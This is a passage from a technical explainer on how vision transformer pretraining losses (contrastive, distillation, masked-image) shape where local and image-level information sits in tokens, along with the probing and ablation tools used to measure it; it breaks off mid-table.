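# How pretraining objectives shape where information is stored in vision transformers

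## Vision transformers and ways to locate information in them

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that treats an image as a sequence of small square patches and keeps one vector, called a token, for each patch. Engineers use vision transformers to classify images, outline objects, estimate depth and feed pictures into chatbots. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), adapting the transformer from language processing with as few changes as possible.

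Each patch token starts out as a description of its own patch. By the last layer, it may still hold mostly local information, such as the patch's position, colour, texture or the object part in it. It may instead hold image-level information, such as the class of the whole picture, or a mixture of the two. The outcome depends partly on the training objective. This matters for inspecting a model region by region, because a token is a bad guide to its own patch if most of its content came from elsewhere in the image.

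### One image through ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It has 12 layers, tokens of 768 numbers and about 86 million parameters. The model cuts a 224 × 224 colour image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The same learned matrix maps each patch's colour values to a token of length 768 (the two numbers match by coincidence at this size). The network then adds a CLS token, short for "class", at the front, for a total of 197 tokens. The CLS token belongs to no patch and starts out identical for every image.

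The tokens don't yet record where each patch came from, so the network adds a learned position embedding to each one, with a separate vector for each position in the sequence. These embeddings contain no information about rows and columns before training, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that afterwards nearby patches have similar embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column. Leaving the embeddings out lowered accuracy on ImageNet, the standard classification benchmark, from 64.2% to 61.4% in a test with five labelled images per class. Evidently, the patches provide much of the information needed to classify an image even without their positions.

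Each layer then does two things to the tokens $z$:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Layer norm (LN) subtracts the mean of a token's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The MLP is a two-layer network that expands each token to 3,072 numbers and then reduces it back to 768. Both process each token separately, so tokens exchange content only in multi-head self-attention (MSA).

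There, each of 12 heads multiplies every token by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, of 64 numbers each. For token $i$ the head computes

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one over all 197 tokens $j$, so $o_i$ is a weighted average of values. The layer concatenates the outputs of the 12 heads, multiplies them by one more matrix, and adds the result to token $i$'s existing vector. This addition, like the one after the MLP, is a residual connection. After the twelfth layer and a final layer norm, the classifier uses only the CLS token.

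### Why a patch token can hold anything

The attention formula has no term for distance. If $q_i$ matches $k_j$ much better than it matches any other key, $A_{ij}$ is close to 1 and the head copies $v_j$ into token $i$, whether patch $j$ is adjacent to patch $i$ or in the opposite corner of the image.

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* that transformers with trainable position embeddings can approximate, as closely as one likes, any continuous function from one sequence of token vectors to another of the same shape on a closed and bounded domain. Two heads of size one per layer are enough, given enough layers. One such function gives every token the content of the diagonally opposite patch, so the architecture does not force a patch token to keep describing its own patch. The proof leaves out layer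 norm, and the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not which weights training will find.

Residual connections tend to keep information about a patch in that patch's token. Each layer adds its output to the token, so earlier content remains until a later layer cancels or outweighs it. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the length of the vector each residual connection carries forward with the length of the vector the layer adds. For patch tokens in the second half of the network, the vector carried forward was longer. At the last layer, tokens from the interior of the image still resembled their own patch more than any other.

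The same paper describes a nearly identical network trained without a CLS token, so that the classifier read the average of all patch tokens. The final tokens in this network were much less tied to their patches, and a single one predicted the class about as well as all of them pooled. In the CLS version, single patch tokens predicted the class poorly. The two networks had the same labels and layers but differed in which tokens the training signal reached directly.

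### Pretraining and frozen features

Pretraining means training a network once, on a large collection of images and with a general objective, before its final use is decided. The objective may use labels, captions or only the images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues mostly used labels, on up to 303 million images. They then replaced the classifier with one suited to the new task and fine-tuned the network, which means they continued training all its weights.

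It takes less compute to freeze the weights and fit a small model to the tokens. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, did this with fourteen networks and estimated the joint angles of a hand from the best of them with a mean error of 6.1°, using about 6,000 new parameters. Where information is stored matters most in this kind of use, because the small model can use only what the tokens already contain and has to read the tokens that contain it.

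### Linear probes

A linear probe is that same small model put to a diagnostic use: freeze the network, take a token $z$, and fit $\hat{y} = Wz + b$ to predict some property $y$. Alain and Bengio introduced the idea in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Three versions recur in work on patch tokens, and Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, used all three:

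- The position probe predicts which cell of the grid a token came from. ViT-B/16 has 196 cells, so guessing scores 0.5%.
- The pixel probe reconstructs the colour values of the token's own patch, and the score is the squared error.
- The class probe predicts the class of the whole image from one token.

Successfully predicting a patch's position or pixels from its token is evidence that the token holds local information, while successfully predicting the image's class is evidence that it holds image-level information. A token can support both kinds of prediction. In the largest model of DINOv2, a family that Meta trained without labels, predictions from ordinary patch tokens were correct 45% of the time for the patch's exact position and 50% of the time for the image's class. Class predictions from the CLS token were correct 82% of the time.

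Researchers keep the probe linear so that it can't do much computation of its own. This restriction may sacrifice little accuracy. In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), linear probes with 769 parameters recovered the depth of each patch at least as well as small networks with 257 times as many. But when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

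A linear probe can find information that the network does not use. For example, in a classifier that reads only the CLS token, nothing after the last layer uses its patch tokens, so they don't affect the prediction, even if a probe can read information from them.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probe accuracy alone would identify the wrong layer as the one vision transformers use to count objects. The study tested which tokens the models use by activation patching, which means replacing a token's vector with the one from a different image and observing the output. A probe decoded the count accurately from final-layer object tokens, but replacing those tokens did not change the output. The count was only weakly decodable from middle-layer object tokens, yet replacing them changed the prediction.

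Probes can also recover a property that was not useful in training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes recovered tense from one such model 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with, but some remained when the researchers started from random vectors.

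Shkolnikov's results on hand angles show that current vision-language models can also encode information more accurately than their written answers convey it. A probe on the frozen model Qwen2.5-VL-3B was off by 7.3° on average, while the model's best written answers were off by 20°.

### Norms and cosine similarity

The norm of a token is its length, $\lVert z \rVert$. It takes little compute to measure and carries no direct information about content. Layer norm also removes almost all of it before the next attention step, so multiplying a token by ten hardly changes the queries, keys and values. Length does affect how much a layer can change a token by adding to it.

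Cosine similarity, $z_i \cdot z_j / (\lVert z_i \rVert \lVert z_j \rVert)$, compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is a natural test of whether two tokens hold the same information, but a few very large coordinates can distort the result. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, though they have only the first coordinate in common. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, traced a published disagreement to this distortion. In the giant DINOv2 model, a handful of coordinates gave one register token (an extra token that belongs to no patch) an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across different images. That similarity suggests that the token holds nothing specific to the image, but layer norm scales those coordinates down before attention, so the network can still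 use the coordinates that do vary.

### Centred kernel alignment

To compare sets of tokens that have different lengths or come from different networks, researchers mostly use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought into this field. Run the same $n$ images through both networks. Put the vectors from one into the rows of a matrix $X$ and those from the other into $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. Then

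$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The right-hand form is the easier one to interpret. $XX^\top$ is a table of how similar each pair of images is according to the first network, and CKA measures how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. Rotating the vectors or multiplying them all by one constant leaves the score alone. Stretching some directions more than others changes it. To study location, Raghu and colleagues let $X$ be the final token at one grid position and $Y$ the raw pixels at another, and repeated this for every patch. This is how they found that tokens stay close to their own patches.

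CKA deserves more caution than it usually gets. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single point far enough away in one of two identical sets brings the score close to zero for sets of realistic size. This matters in networks where a few token vectors are several times longer than the rest. The usual estimator can also overestimate similarity when the two sets differ greatly in their number of dimensions, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) notes that high similarity between layers of one ViT may partly reflect the residual connections.

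Shkolnikov found no correlation between CKA and the difference in probe accuracy among 28 pairs of models, so a high CKA score does not imply that two models are equally useful. Probes predicted hand angles almost equally well from both models in the least similar pair, which had a CKA of 0.41.

### Attention distance

Attention distance measures how far across the image an attention head gathers information. For a query patch at position $p_i$, it is $\sum_j A_{ij} \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert$ in pixels, where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight on patch $j$, averaged over patches and images. In the lowest layers, some heads have short distances and others span most of the image. In the upper layers, nearly all heads have long distances. Raghu and colleagues found that large ViTs trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images did not develop these short-range heads.

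Heads with the same average attention distance can have very different attention patterns. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the whole 14 × 14 grid has an average distance of a little under 120 pixels, and so does a head that copies from one particular patch at that range. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) therefore also reports the entropy of the attention weights, which separates the two cases. Neither measure depends on what the value vectors contain or on what reaches a token through the residual connection.

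### Ablation

Ablation and activation patching are the main ways to test whether a model uses a piece of information. Ablation removes part of the model's computation and measures how much worse the model performs. Researchers can delete tokens, cut the attention weights to them, or overwrite them. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) overwrites tokens with an average over all images and positions, and repeats the procedure at random positions as a control.

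Shkolnikov removed the 100 longest patch tokens from each image in a head-pose task, and the share of variance that the probe explained fell by 0.126. In the control, removing 100 random tokens lowered it by 0.107, so most of the drop came from losing that many tokens, regardless of which ones. This weakens his evidence that the pose information sits in the longest tokens.

Interpreting a deletion experiment also requires knowing whether the measured error is the probe's or the network's. *From Edges to Depth* reports that deleting one direction from the tokens raised a probe's error in predicting depth by 165%, while deleting random directions raised it by less than 1%. This result shows very precisely where the probe can read depth, but not whether the network relies on that direction.

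An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret, because a copy of the information may survive elsewhere. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), swapping the tokens of the plotted dots at the first layer changed the answer every time. In later layers, the information was spread over more tokens. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the left-to-right order of objects was stored largely in background tokens, so swapping only the objects' own tokens did not reliably change the answer.

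### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of features from the tokens themselves, without labels. It computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e z + b_e)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $f$ has many more entries than $z$, often tens of thousands. It then rebuilds the token as $\hat{z} = W_d f + b_d$. Training minimises

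$$L = \lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_m |f_m|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of $f$ to zero, so that each token becomes a sum of a few columns of $W_d$. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. A researcher looks at the patches where a feature is most active, names it, for example, "wheel", and can then draw its activity as a grid over any image.

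The features in the dictionary depend on its size and on $\lambda$, their names are human guesses, and $\hat{z}$ always misses part of $z$. As with probes, a "wheel" feature found in a token may play no part in the output, and an ablation is needed to test whether it does.

### Attention maps and feature maps

Attention maps and feature maps appear throughout this literature, and people confuse them. An attention map is the grid of attention weights from the CLS token to each patch, usually in the last layer and averaged over heads. A feature map is a grid of a quantity computed from the patch tokens themselves, most often their norms.

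An artifact is a spot in either map that does not correspond to the image content there. A high-norm token is a patch token several times longer than the others in the same model. An invented image of four patches shows how these can come apart (the weight of the CLS token on itself is left out):

| Patch | Attention weight from CLS | Token norm | Length of value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.15 | 12 | 10 |
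| Dog's body | 0.10 | 11 | 10 |
| Grass | 0.70 | 12 | 1 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 90 | 10 |

The attention map has one bright spot, on the grass, while the feature map's only bright spot is on the sky. Both are artifacts, but only the sky is a high-norm token. The grass can receive high attention without a high norm because attention weights depend on queries and keys computed after layer norm, which has already removed the token's length. The last column also matters because each patch contributes its attention weight times its value vector to the CLS token. The grass therefore adds a vector of length 0.7 and the dog's head adds one of length 1.5, even though the attention map is brightest on the grass.

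Baxevanakis and colleagues found this in real models too. The attention and feature maps nearly coincide in the giant DINOv2 model, which much of the early work relied on, but in the next size down, the attention map has a dominant artifact where the feature map shows nothing unusual.

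## Which tokens each pretraining loss trains

Every pretraining objective is expressed as a loss, a number that measures how far some of the network's outputs are from a target. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss would change if each token or weight changed slightly, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. If the loss does not depend on a token, that token's gradient is zero and training does not directly shape its content. This is how the two networks of Raghu and colleagues could have the same labels and layers but still store class information in different tokens.

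An image-level loss depends on one vector for the whole image, either the CLS token or an average of the patch tokens. A patch loss compares the output at each of many patch positions with a separate target. A useful comparison of losses covers which output tokens each loss uses, what its target is, and which differences between views of an image it trains the network to ignore.

### The gradient of a loss on the CLS token

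Supervised classification is the simplest image-level loss. *All Tokens Matter* (2021) writes it as $L = H(z^{\mathrm{cls}}, y)$, where $z^{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the CLS token after the last layer, $y$ is the label, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the classifier gives the label a high probability. None of the 196 patch tokens $z^i$ appears in the formula, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^{i}} = 0 \quad \text{for every patch } i.$$

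The last MLP processes each token separately, so the patch tokens that enter it have zero gradient too. Within the last layer, a patch can affect the loss only through its key and value, which the CLS token attends to.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CODI*, worked out how the gradient divides among patches along this path. For one attention head, let $A_i$ be the weight that the CLS token puts on token $i$, $s_i$ the query-key score behind that weight, $o = \sum_j A_j v_j$ the head's output, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $o$. Then

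$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = A_i\, g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = A_i\; g \cdot (v_i - o).$$

By the first equation, a patch's value vector receives gradient in proportion to the attention on it. In the previous section's invented four-patch image, the grass patch has an attention weight of 0.70 and the sky patch 0.05, so the grass patch would receive 14 times as much gradient, regardless of what the two patches contain. Because the weights sum to one, any attention on register tokens reduces the gradient that the patches receive.

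The second equation describes how the attention changes. If moving $o$ towards $v_i$ would lower the loss, training raises patch $i$'s score, and raises it more if the patch already has a lot of attention. Dai and colleagues prove that if every patch in some set helps in this sense and no token outside it does, the set's share of attention never falls. They also prove that when a few patches are enough to bring the loss close to its minimum, the head can put nearly all its attention on them with almost no increase in loss. An image-level loss therefore does little to make the network use every patch.

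The derivation covers only one attention step. In earlier layers, a patch also receives gradient through other patches that attend to it and are attended to in later layers. But in a trained network with many heads and with registers, Dai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.925 between a patch's attention weight and the size of its gradient from an image-level loss. The one-step formula therefore ranks patches well by gradient size.

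*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), a study of robot-control networks, states the same distinction in general form. When a loss acts on a visual token's own output, part of the gradient flows directly back along the residual connection at that position. When the loss acts on a special token, the gradient reaches visual tokens only through one or more attention steps.

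Patch tokens also change during training because they share weights with the CLS token. Under a CLS-only loss, the last layer's query matrix and MLP receive gradient only through the CLS token, but the network also applies them to all 196 patch tokens. A segmentation model that uses the final patch tokens therefore relies on a computation tuned for the CLS token.

It is unclear how much this shared tuning shapes the patches, because the network can separate CLS tokens from patch tokens. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the layer norm before attention brings the similarity between the two types close to zero, and that some dimensions are used by only one type. The same matrix can therefore affect each type differently.

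### Contrastive losses

Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced MoCo v3. It takes two random crops of each image and alters them independently, by flipping, colour changes, conversion to greyscale, blurring and solarisation (inverting the bright pixels). One network turns the first crop into a vector $q$. A second network, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the first one's, turns the other crop into the matching vector $k^+$. The vectors $k^-$ come from the other images in the batch. The loss is

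$$L = \log \sum_{k} e^{\,q \cdot k/\tau} \; - \; \frac{q \cdot k^+}{\tau}$$

where $k$ runs over $k^+$ and all the $k^-$, and $\tau = 0.2$. A batch of 4,096 images gives each $q$ one match and 4,095 non-matches. Writing $p_k$ for the share of vector $k$ in the sum, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_k p_k\, k - k^+\Big),$$

so a training step moves $q$ towards its match and away from the vectors that most resemble it.

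Both $q$ and $k$ come from the CLS token after the last layer, through small MLPs called heads that researchers discard after training. The loss therefore applies directly to only one output token, and its target is another view of the same image. It trains the network to ignore whatever the random alterations change, including colour, blur and the exact position of the crop, and to keep what distinguishes the image from 4,095 others.

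Position within the image seems to help little with this. When Chen and colleagues removed the position embeddings, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.5% to 74.9%, and they concluded that the model had not made good use of positions.

Replacing the CLS token with an average of the patch tokens barely changed accuracy, at 76.3%, but it changed how the gradient reaches the patch tokens. Each of the 196 patch tokens now receives the same gradient, equal to 1/196 of the gradient on the average. Two networks with nearly the same benchmark score could therefore store very different information in their patch tokens.

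CLIP, which OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), replaces the second crop with a caption. An image network and a text network each produce a vector of length one, $x_i$ for image $i$ and $y_i$ for its caption, and the loss over a batch of $N$ pairs is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i \cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i \cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i \cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_j \cdot y_i}}\right)$$

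where $t$ is a learned scale. The first term asks for the right caption among all captions in the batch, and the second for the right image among all images. CLIP trained on 400 million pairs with $N$ = 32,768. SigLIP, from Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, instead treats every image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question, which removes the sums over the batch.

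The vision transformers in CLIP follow Dosovitskiy and colleagues' design, so the gradient again enters through the CLS token. However, CLIP is trained to ignore different things than MoCo v3 is. Its only random alteration is a square crop, so training does not encourage it to discard colour, which captions often mention. Training does little to encourage it to keep anything that captions leave out. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) argues against training on captions for this reason, since complex pixel-level information may never surface under such a loss.

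### DINO's loss on the CLS token

DINO also compares views of one image but does without the non-matching pairs. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, train a student network to match a teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. A head on each network's CLS token produces $K$ scores, and a softmax, the same exponentiate-and-normalise step as in attention, turns them into a probability distribution. The categories have no preset meaning. With $P_t$ and $P_s$ for the teacher's and the student's distributions, the loss is

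$$L_{\mathrm{DINO}} = -\sum_{x}\;\sum_{x' \neq x} P_t(x) \cdot \log P_s(x')$$

Here $x$ runs over two large crops, each typically covering more than half of the image, and $x'$ runs over these and several small crops. The teacher processes only the large crops. A small crop measures 96 × 96 pixels, or 36 patches of the usual size, and the student has to use it to predict the teacher's output for a much larger part of the image. This favours features that the small and large crops share, such as the kind of object they show. As in MoCo v3, the loss also teaches the network to ignore colour changes, blur and solarisation.

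The gradient with respect to the student's scores is $(P_s - P_t)/\tau_s$, where $\tau_s = 0.1$ divides the scores before the softmax. This gradient enters the network at the CLS token and spreads to the patches through attention, as in the derivation above. The teacher receives no gradient.

Without non-matching pairs, both networks could reach a low loss by giving the same output for every image. Caron and colleagues prevent this by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's scores, which stops one category from taking over, and by sharpening the teacher's distribution, which stops it from becoming uniform.

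### Pixels as targets

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in missing patches. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, remove a random 75% of the patches. From an image of 196 patches, the vision transformer, here the encoder, processes only the 49 that remain. A smaller transformer, the decoder, then receives the 49 encoded tokens along with 147 copies of a learned mask token, each with a position embedding that marks which patch is missing. It predicts the pixels $\hat{x}_i$ of each missing patch, and the loss over the set $M$ of missing patches is the mean squared error:

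$$L_{\mathrm{MAE}} = \frac{1}{768\,|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

For one image, then, MAE checks 147 × 768 = 112,896 predicted values against the original, while DINO scores one CLS token per view.

MAE's loss is computed on the decoder's predictions for the 147 masked patches, and its gradient reaches the 49 encoded tokens only through the decoder's attention. The loss excludes the visible patches, so an encoded token does not have to reproduce its own pixels. It does have to help the decoder predict the masked patches, which should require information about its own patch's appearance and position. With a CLS-only loss, a single token gathers information from the patches in the last layer, whereas in MAE 147 positions do. Each position requires different information, so most visible patches are probably useful to at least one of them.

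The decoder also affects how much pixel detail the encoder's last layer must retain. He and colleagues found that deepening the decoder from one layer to eight raised the accuracy of a linear probe for the image's class from 65.5% to 73.5%. They argue that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, and that a deep decoder does this work in place of the encoder.

MAE takes both its input and its target from a single view of each image, so the loss does not train the network to ignore crops or colour changes. One variant rescales each target patch by its own mean and standard deviation, so the network does not have to predict the patch's overall brightness and contrast. This variant reached 85.4% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 84.9% without rescaling.

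Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SimMIM*, put the mask tokens through the encoder itself. By default they hide 60% of the image in squares of 32 × 32 pixels and predict the missing pixels with a single linear layer, using the mean absolute error:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimMIM}} = \frac{1}{n_M}\lVert \hat{x}_M - x_M \rVert_1$$

where $n_M$ is the number of hidden pixel values. The survey *Masked Modeling for Self-supervised Representation Learning on Vision and Beyond* (2024) explains why so simple a layer is enough. SimMIM's mask tokens gather content from the visible patches inside the encoder, whereas MAE leaves that exchange to the decoder.

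When the encoder processes mask tokens and a linear layer makes the predictions, the loss sends gradient to the encoder's outputs only at the hidden positions. The linear layer reads each token separately, so the last-layer outputs of visible patches get zero gradient, as all patch outputs do under a CLS-only loss. In later use every patch is visible, so people use the outputs that the loss does not train directly. When He et al. put mask tokens in an MAE's encoder, the accuracy of the class probe fell from 73.5% to 59.6%. They suggest that the mismatch between training and later use may be the cause.

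*BEiT* (2021) changes the target. It hides about 40% of the patches in blocks, and a separate network trained beforehand, the tokeniser, assigns each hidden patch to one of a fixed set of categories. The vision transformer predicts the category:

$$L_{\mathrm{BEiT}} = -\sum_{i \in M} c_i \cdot \log p_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the rest, and $p_i$ is the predicted distribution. According to *Teaching Matters* (2022), BEiT has no separate decoder, so its gradient also enters at the encoder's outputs for hidden patches. The loss teaches the network to ignore any difference between patches that the tokeniser places in the same category.

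The argument for predicting categories was that predicting pixels pushes a model towards short-range dependencies and fine detail. Later comparisons weaken this argument. Xie and colleagues found that predicting pixels worked no worse than predicting categories. In MAE, models trained on the two kinds of target scored within 0.1 points of each other after fine-tuning, provided the pixels were rescaled.

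### Learned features as targets for patches

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *iBOT*, observed that BEiT's loss and DINO's have the same form, a cross-entropy between a target distribution and a predicted one. They replaced the fixed tokeniser with DINO's teacher. The student receives a crop $\hat{u}$ with some patches masked, the teacher receives the same crop $u$ intact, and at each masked position the student predicts the teacher's output:

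$$L_{\mathrm{iBOT}} = -\sum_{i \in M} P_t(u_i) \cdot \log P_s(\hat{u}_i)$$

In iBOT, Zhou and colleagues add a loss on masked patch tokens to DINO's loss on the CLS token, weighting the two equally. Half of the time they mask nothing, and otherwise they mask between 10% and 50% of the patches, or 20 to 98 out of 196.

At a masked position, the gradient with respect to the student's scores is proportional to $P_s(\hat{u}_i) - P_t(u_i)$. This contains no attention weight, so a masked patch that the CLS token ignores receives as strong a signal as any other. As in SimMIM, the loss gives no direct gradient to the student's last-layer outputs for visible patches. But here the targets are the teacher's outputs for patches it sees unmasked, and the teacher's weights follow the student's, so training ties the outputs for masked and visible patches together.

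The patch term compares two versions of the same crop with the same colours, so it does not itself teach the network to ignore colour or cropping. The targets may do so indirectly, because the CLS loss also shapes the teacher. Zhou and colleagues strengthened this link by giving the CLS token and the patch tokens one shared head, so that the patch targets would carry meaning learned through the CLS loss. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that a student can match such targets while becoming less sensitive to differences in appearance within one object or region.

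In CODI, Dai and colleagues take the mixing further by making the target for each masked patch 90% the teacher's output for that patch and 10% the teacher's output for the CLS token. Every masked position therefore receives some image-level information, no matter how little attention it gets.

DINOv2 combines the two losses at a larger scale:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DINO}} + \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{iBOT}} + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{KoLeo}}$$

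The third term, $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log d_i$, spreads the feature vectors out, where $d_i$ is the distance from vector $i$ to its nearest neighbour in a batch of $n$. Oquab and colleagues trained a network of 1.1 billion parameters on 142 million selected images, with a short final phase at 518 × 518 pixels to help with small objects. At this scale, separate heads for the CLS and patch tokens worked better than a shared one, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues had found. Separate heads remove one link between image-level and patch targets, but both losses still train the same transformer. The smaller DINOv2 models were trained to match the largest one's outputs, so differences between sizes in this family may not come from size alone. DINOv3 keeps both losses and adds Gram anchoring, a term on the similarities between patch tokens.

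Joint-embedding prediction combines MAE's layout with learned targets. In I-JEPA, the version for images that Meta described in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), a moving-average encoder processes the whole image, and the method picks four blocks from its output, each with 15% to 20% of the patches (roughly 29 to 39 out of 196). The trained encoder receives a large block of the image with those areas cut out. A small transformer, the predictor, reads the encoded tokens and predicts the feature vector $s_j$ of every patch in each target block $B_i$:

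$$L_{\mathrm{I\text{-}JEPA}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j \in B_i}\lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j \rVert^2$$

The gradient reaches I-JEPA's encoder through the predictor's attention, as in MAE. I-JEPA does not alter colours or compare different crops, so it does not train the network to ignore changes in colour or crop, although the learned features can still omit fine detail. Each target comes from an encoder that has processed the whole image, so the target may contain information from outside its own patch.

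### Where information should settle

| Method | Outputs that the loss scores | Target | Differences to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | CLS token | Another view | Crop, flip, colour, blur |
| CLIP | CLS token | Caption | Crop, and whatever captions omit |
| DINO | CLS token | Teacher's CLS output for another view | Crop position and size, colour, blur |
| MAE | Decoder outputs for 147 hidden patches | Pixels | None |
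| SimMIM | Encoder outputs for hidden patches | Pixels | None |
| BEiT | Encoder outputs for hidden patches | Tokeniser's category | Detail within a category |
| iBOT, DINOv2 | CLS token and hidden patches | Teacher's CLS output for another view, and its patch outputs for the same view | As DINO for the CLS token; only the masking for patches |
| I-JEPA | Predictor outputs for four blocks | Patch features of a moving-average encoder | None imposed by altered views |

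If the gradients are a good guide, networks trained with MoCo v3, CLIP or DINO should collect image-level information in the CLS token. The patches that the CLS token attends to most should hold information that helps identify the image. What the remaining patches hold is harder to predict, because the loss hardly depends on them in the last layers. Residual connections may keep their content local, but the network could also overwrite them with image-level information with almost no increase in the loss. The easiest patches to overwrite would be those with little content of their own, such as plain background.

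Colour should be easier to recover from MAE and CLIP than from MoCo v3 and DINO, which train the network to ignore it. In MAE, patch tokens should keep their position and appearance up to the encoder's last layer. The image's class should be harder to read with a linear probe, since nothing in the loss trains the network to summarize the whole image.

For iBOT, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, patch tokens should be better at identifying the object or part at their position than at preserving its texture. But their patch losses do not guarantee that the tokens stay local. If a teacher's patch token holds image-level information, the student lowers its loss by predicting that information at the same position, and no term in the loss penalises this. Because the teacher's weights are an average of the student's past weights, training can reinforce image-level information once it enters the patch targets.

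## Contrastive and masked training compared layer by layer

The gradients suggest that contrastive training gathers image-level information in the CLS token, while masked training keeps patch tokens local. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for this difference in two ViT-B/16 networks trained on ImageNet without labels, one with MoCo v3 (contrastive) and the other with SimMIM (masked). Later work supports most of their measurements but gives less support to their conclusion that contrastive features are poorly suited to dense tasks.

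### Attention that ignores the query

Attention distance was much higher in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM, especially in the later layers. Park and colleagues also plotted attention maps for two patch tokens from different parts of the same image. In SimMIM, each patch attended mostly to nearby patches and to similar ones. In MoCo v3's later layers, the two maps were almost the same, and both followed the shape of the main object.

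Park and colleagues call this "attention collapse into homogeneity". The attention weights are nearly the same for every query, though they may vary across the image. *MaiT* (2022) instead uses "attention collapse" to mean that attention maps become alike from layer to layer in very deep networks.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much the attended position depends on the query's position. Each of the $N$ queries counts equally, so $p(q) = 1/N$, and the attention weights give the joint distribution $p(q,k) = A_{qk}/N$. Then

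$$I(q,k) = \sum_{q,k} p(q,k)\log\frac{p(q,k)}{p(q)\,p(k)}, \qquad \mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

where $p(k)$ is the average attention on patch $k$ and $H$ is entropy. NMI is 0 when every query has the same weights, and 1 when each query puts all its weight on a different patch.

Take an image with only two patches, 16 pixels apart. If each patch puts 0.9 of its attention on itself, the joint probabilities are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, and both entropies are 1 bit. The mutual information is $0.9\log_2(0.45/0.25) + 0.1\log_2(0.05/0.25) = 0.53$ bits, so NMI is 0.53. Other patterns give:

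| Pattern | Weights of patch 1 | Weights of patch 2 | Average distance | NMI |
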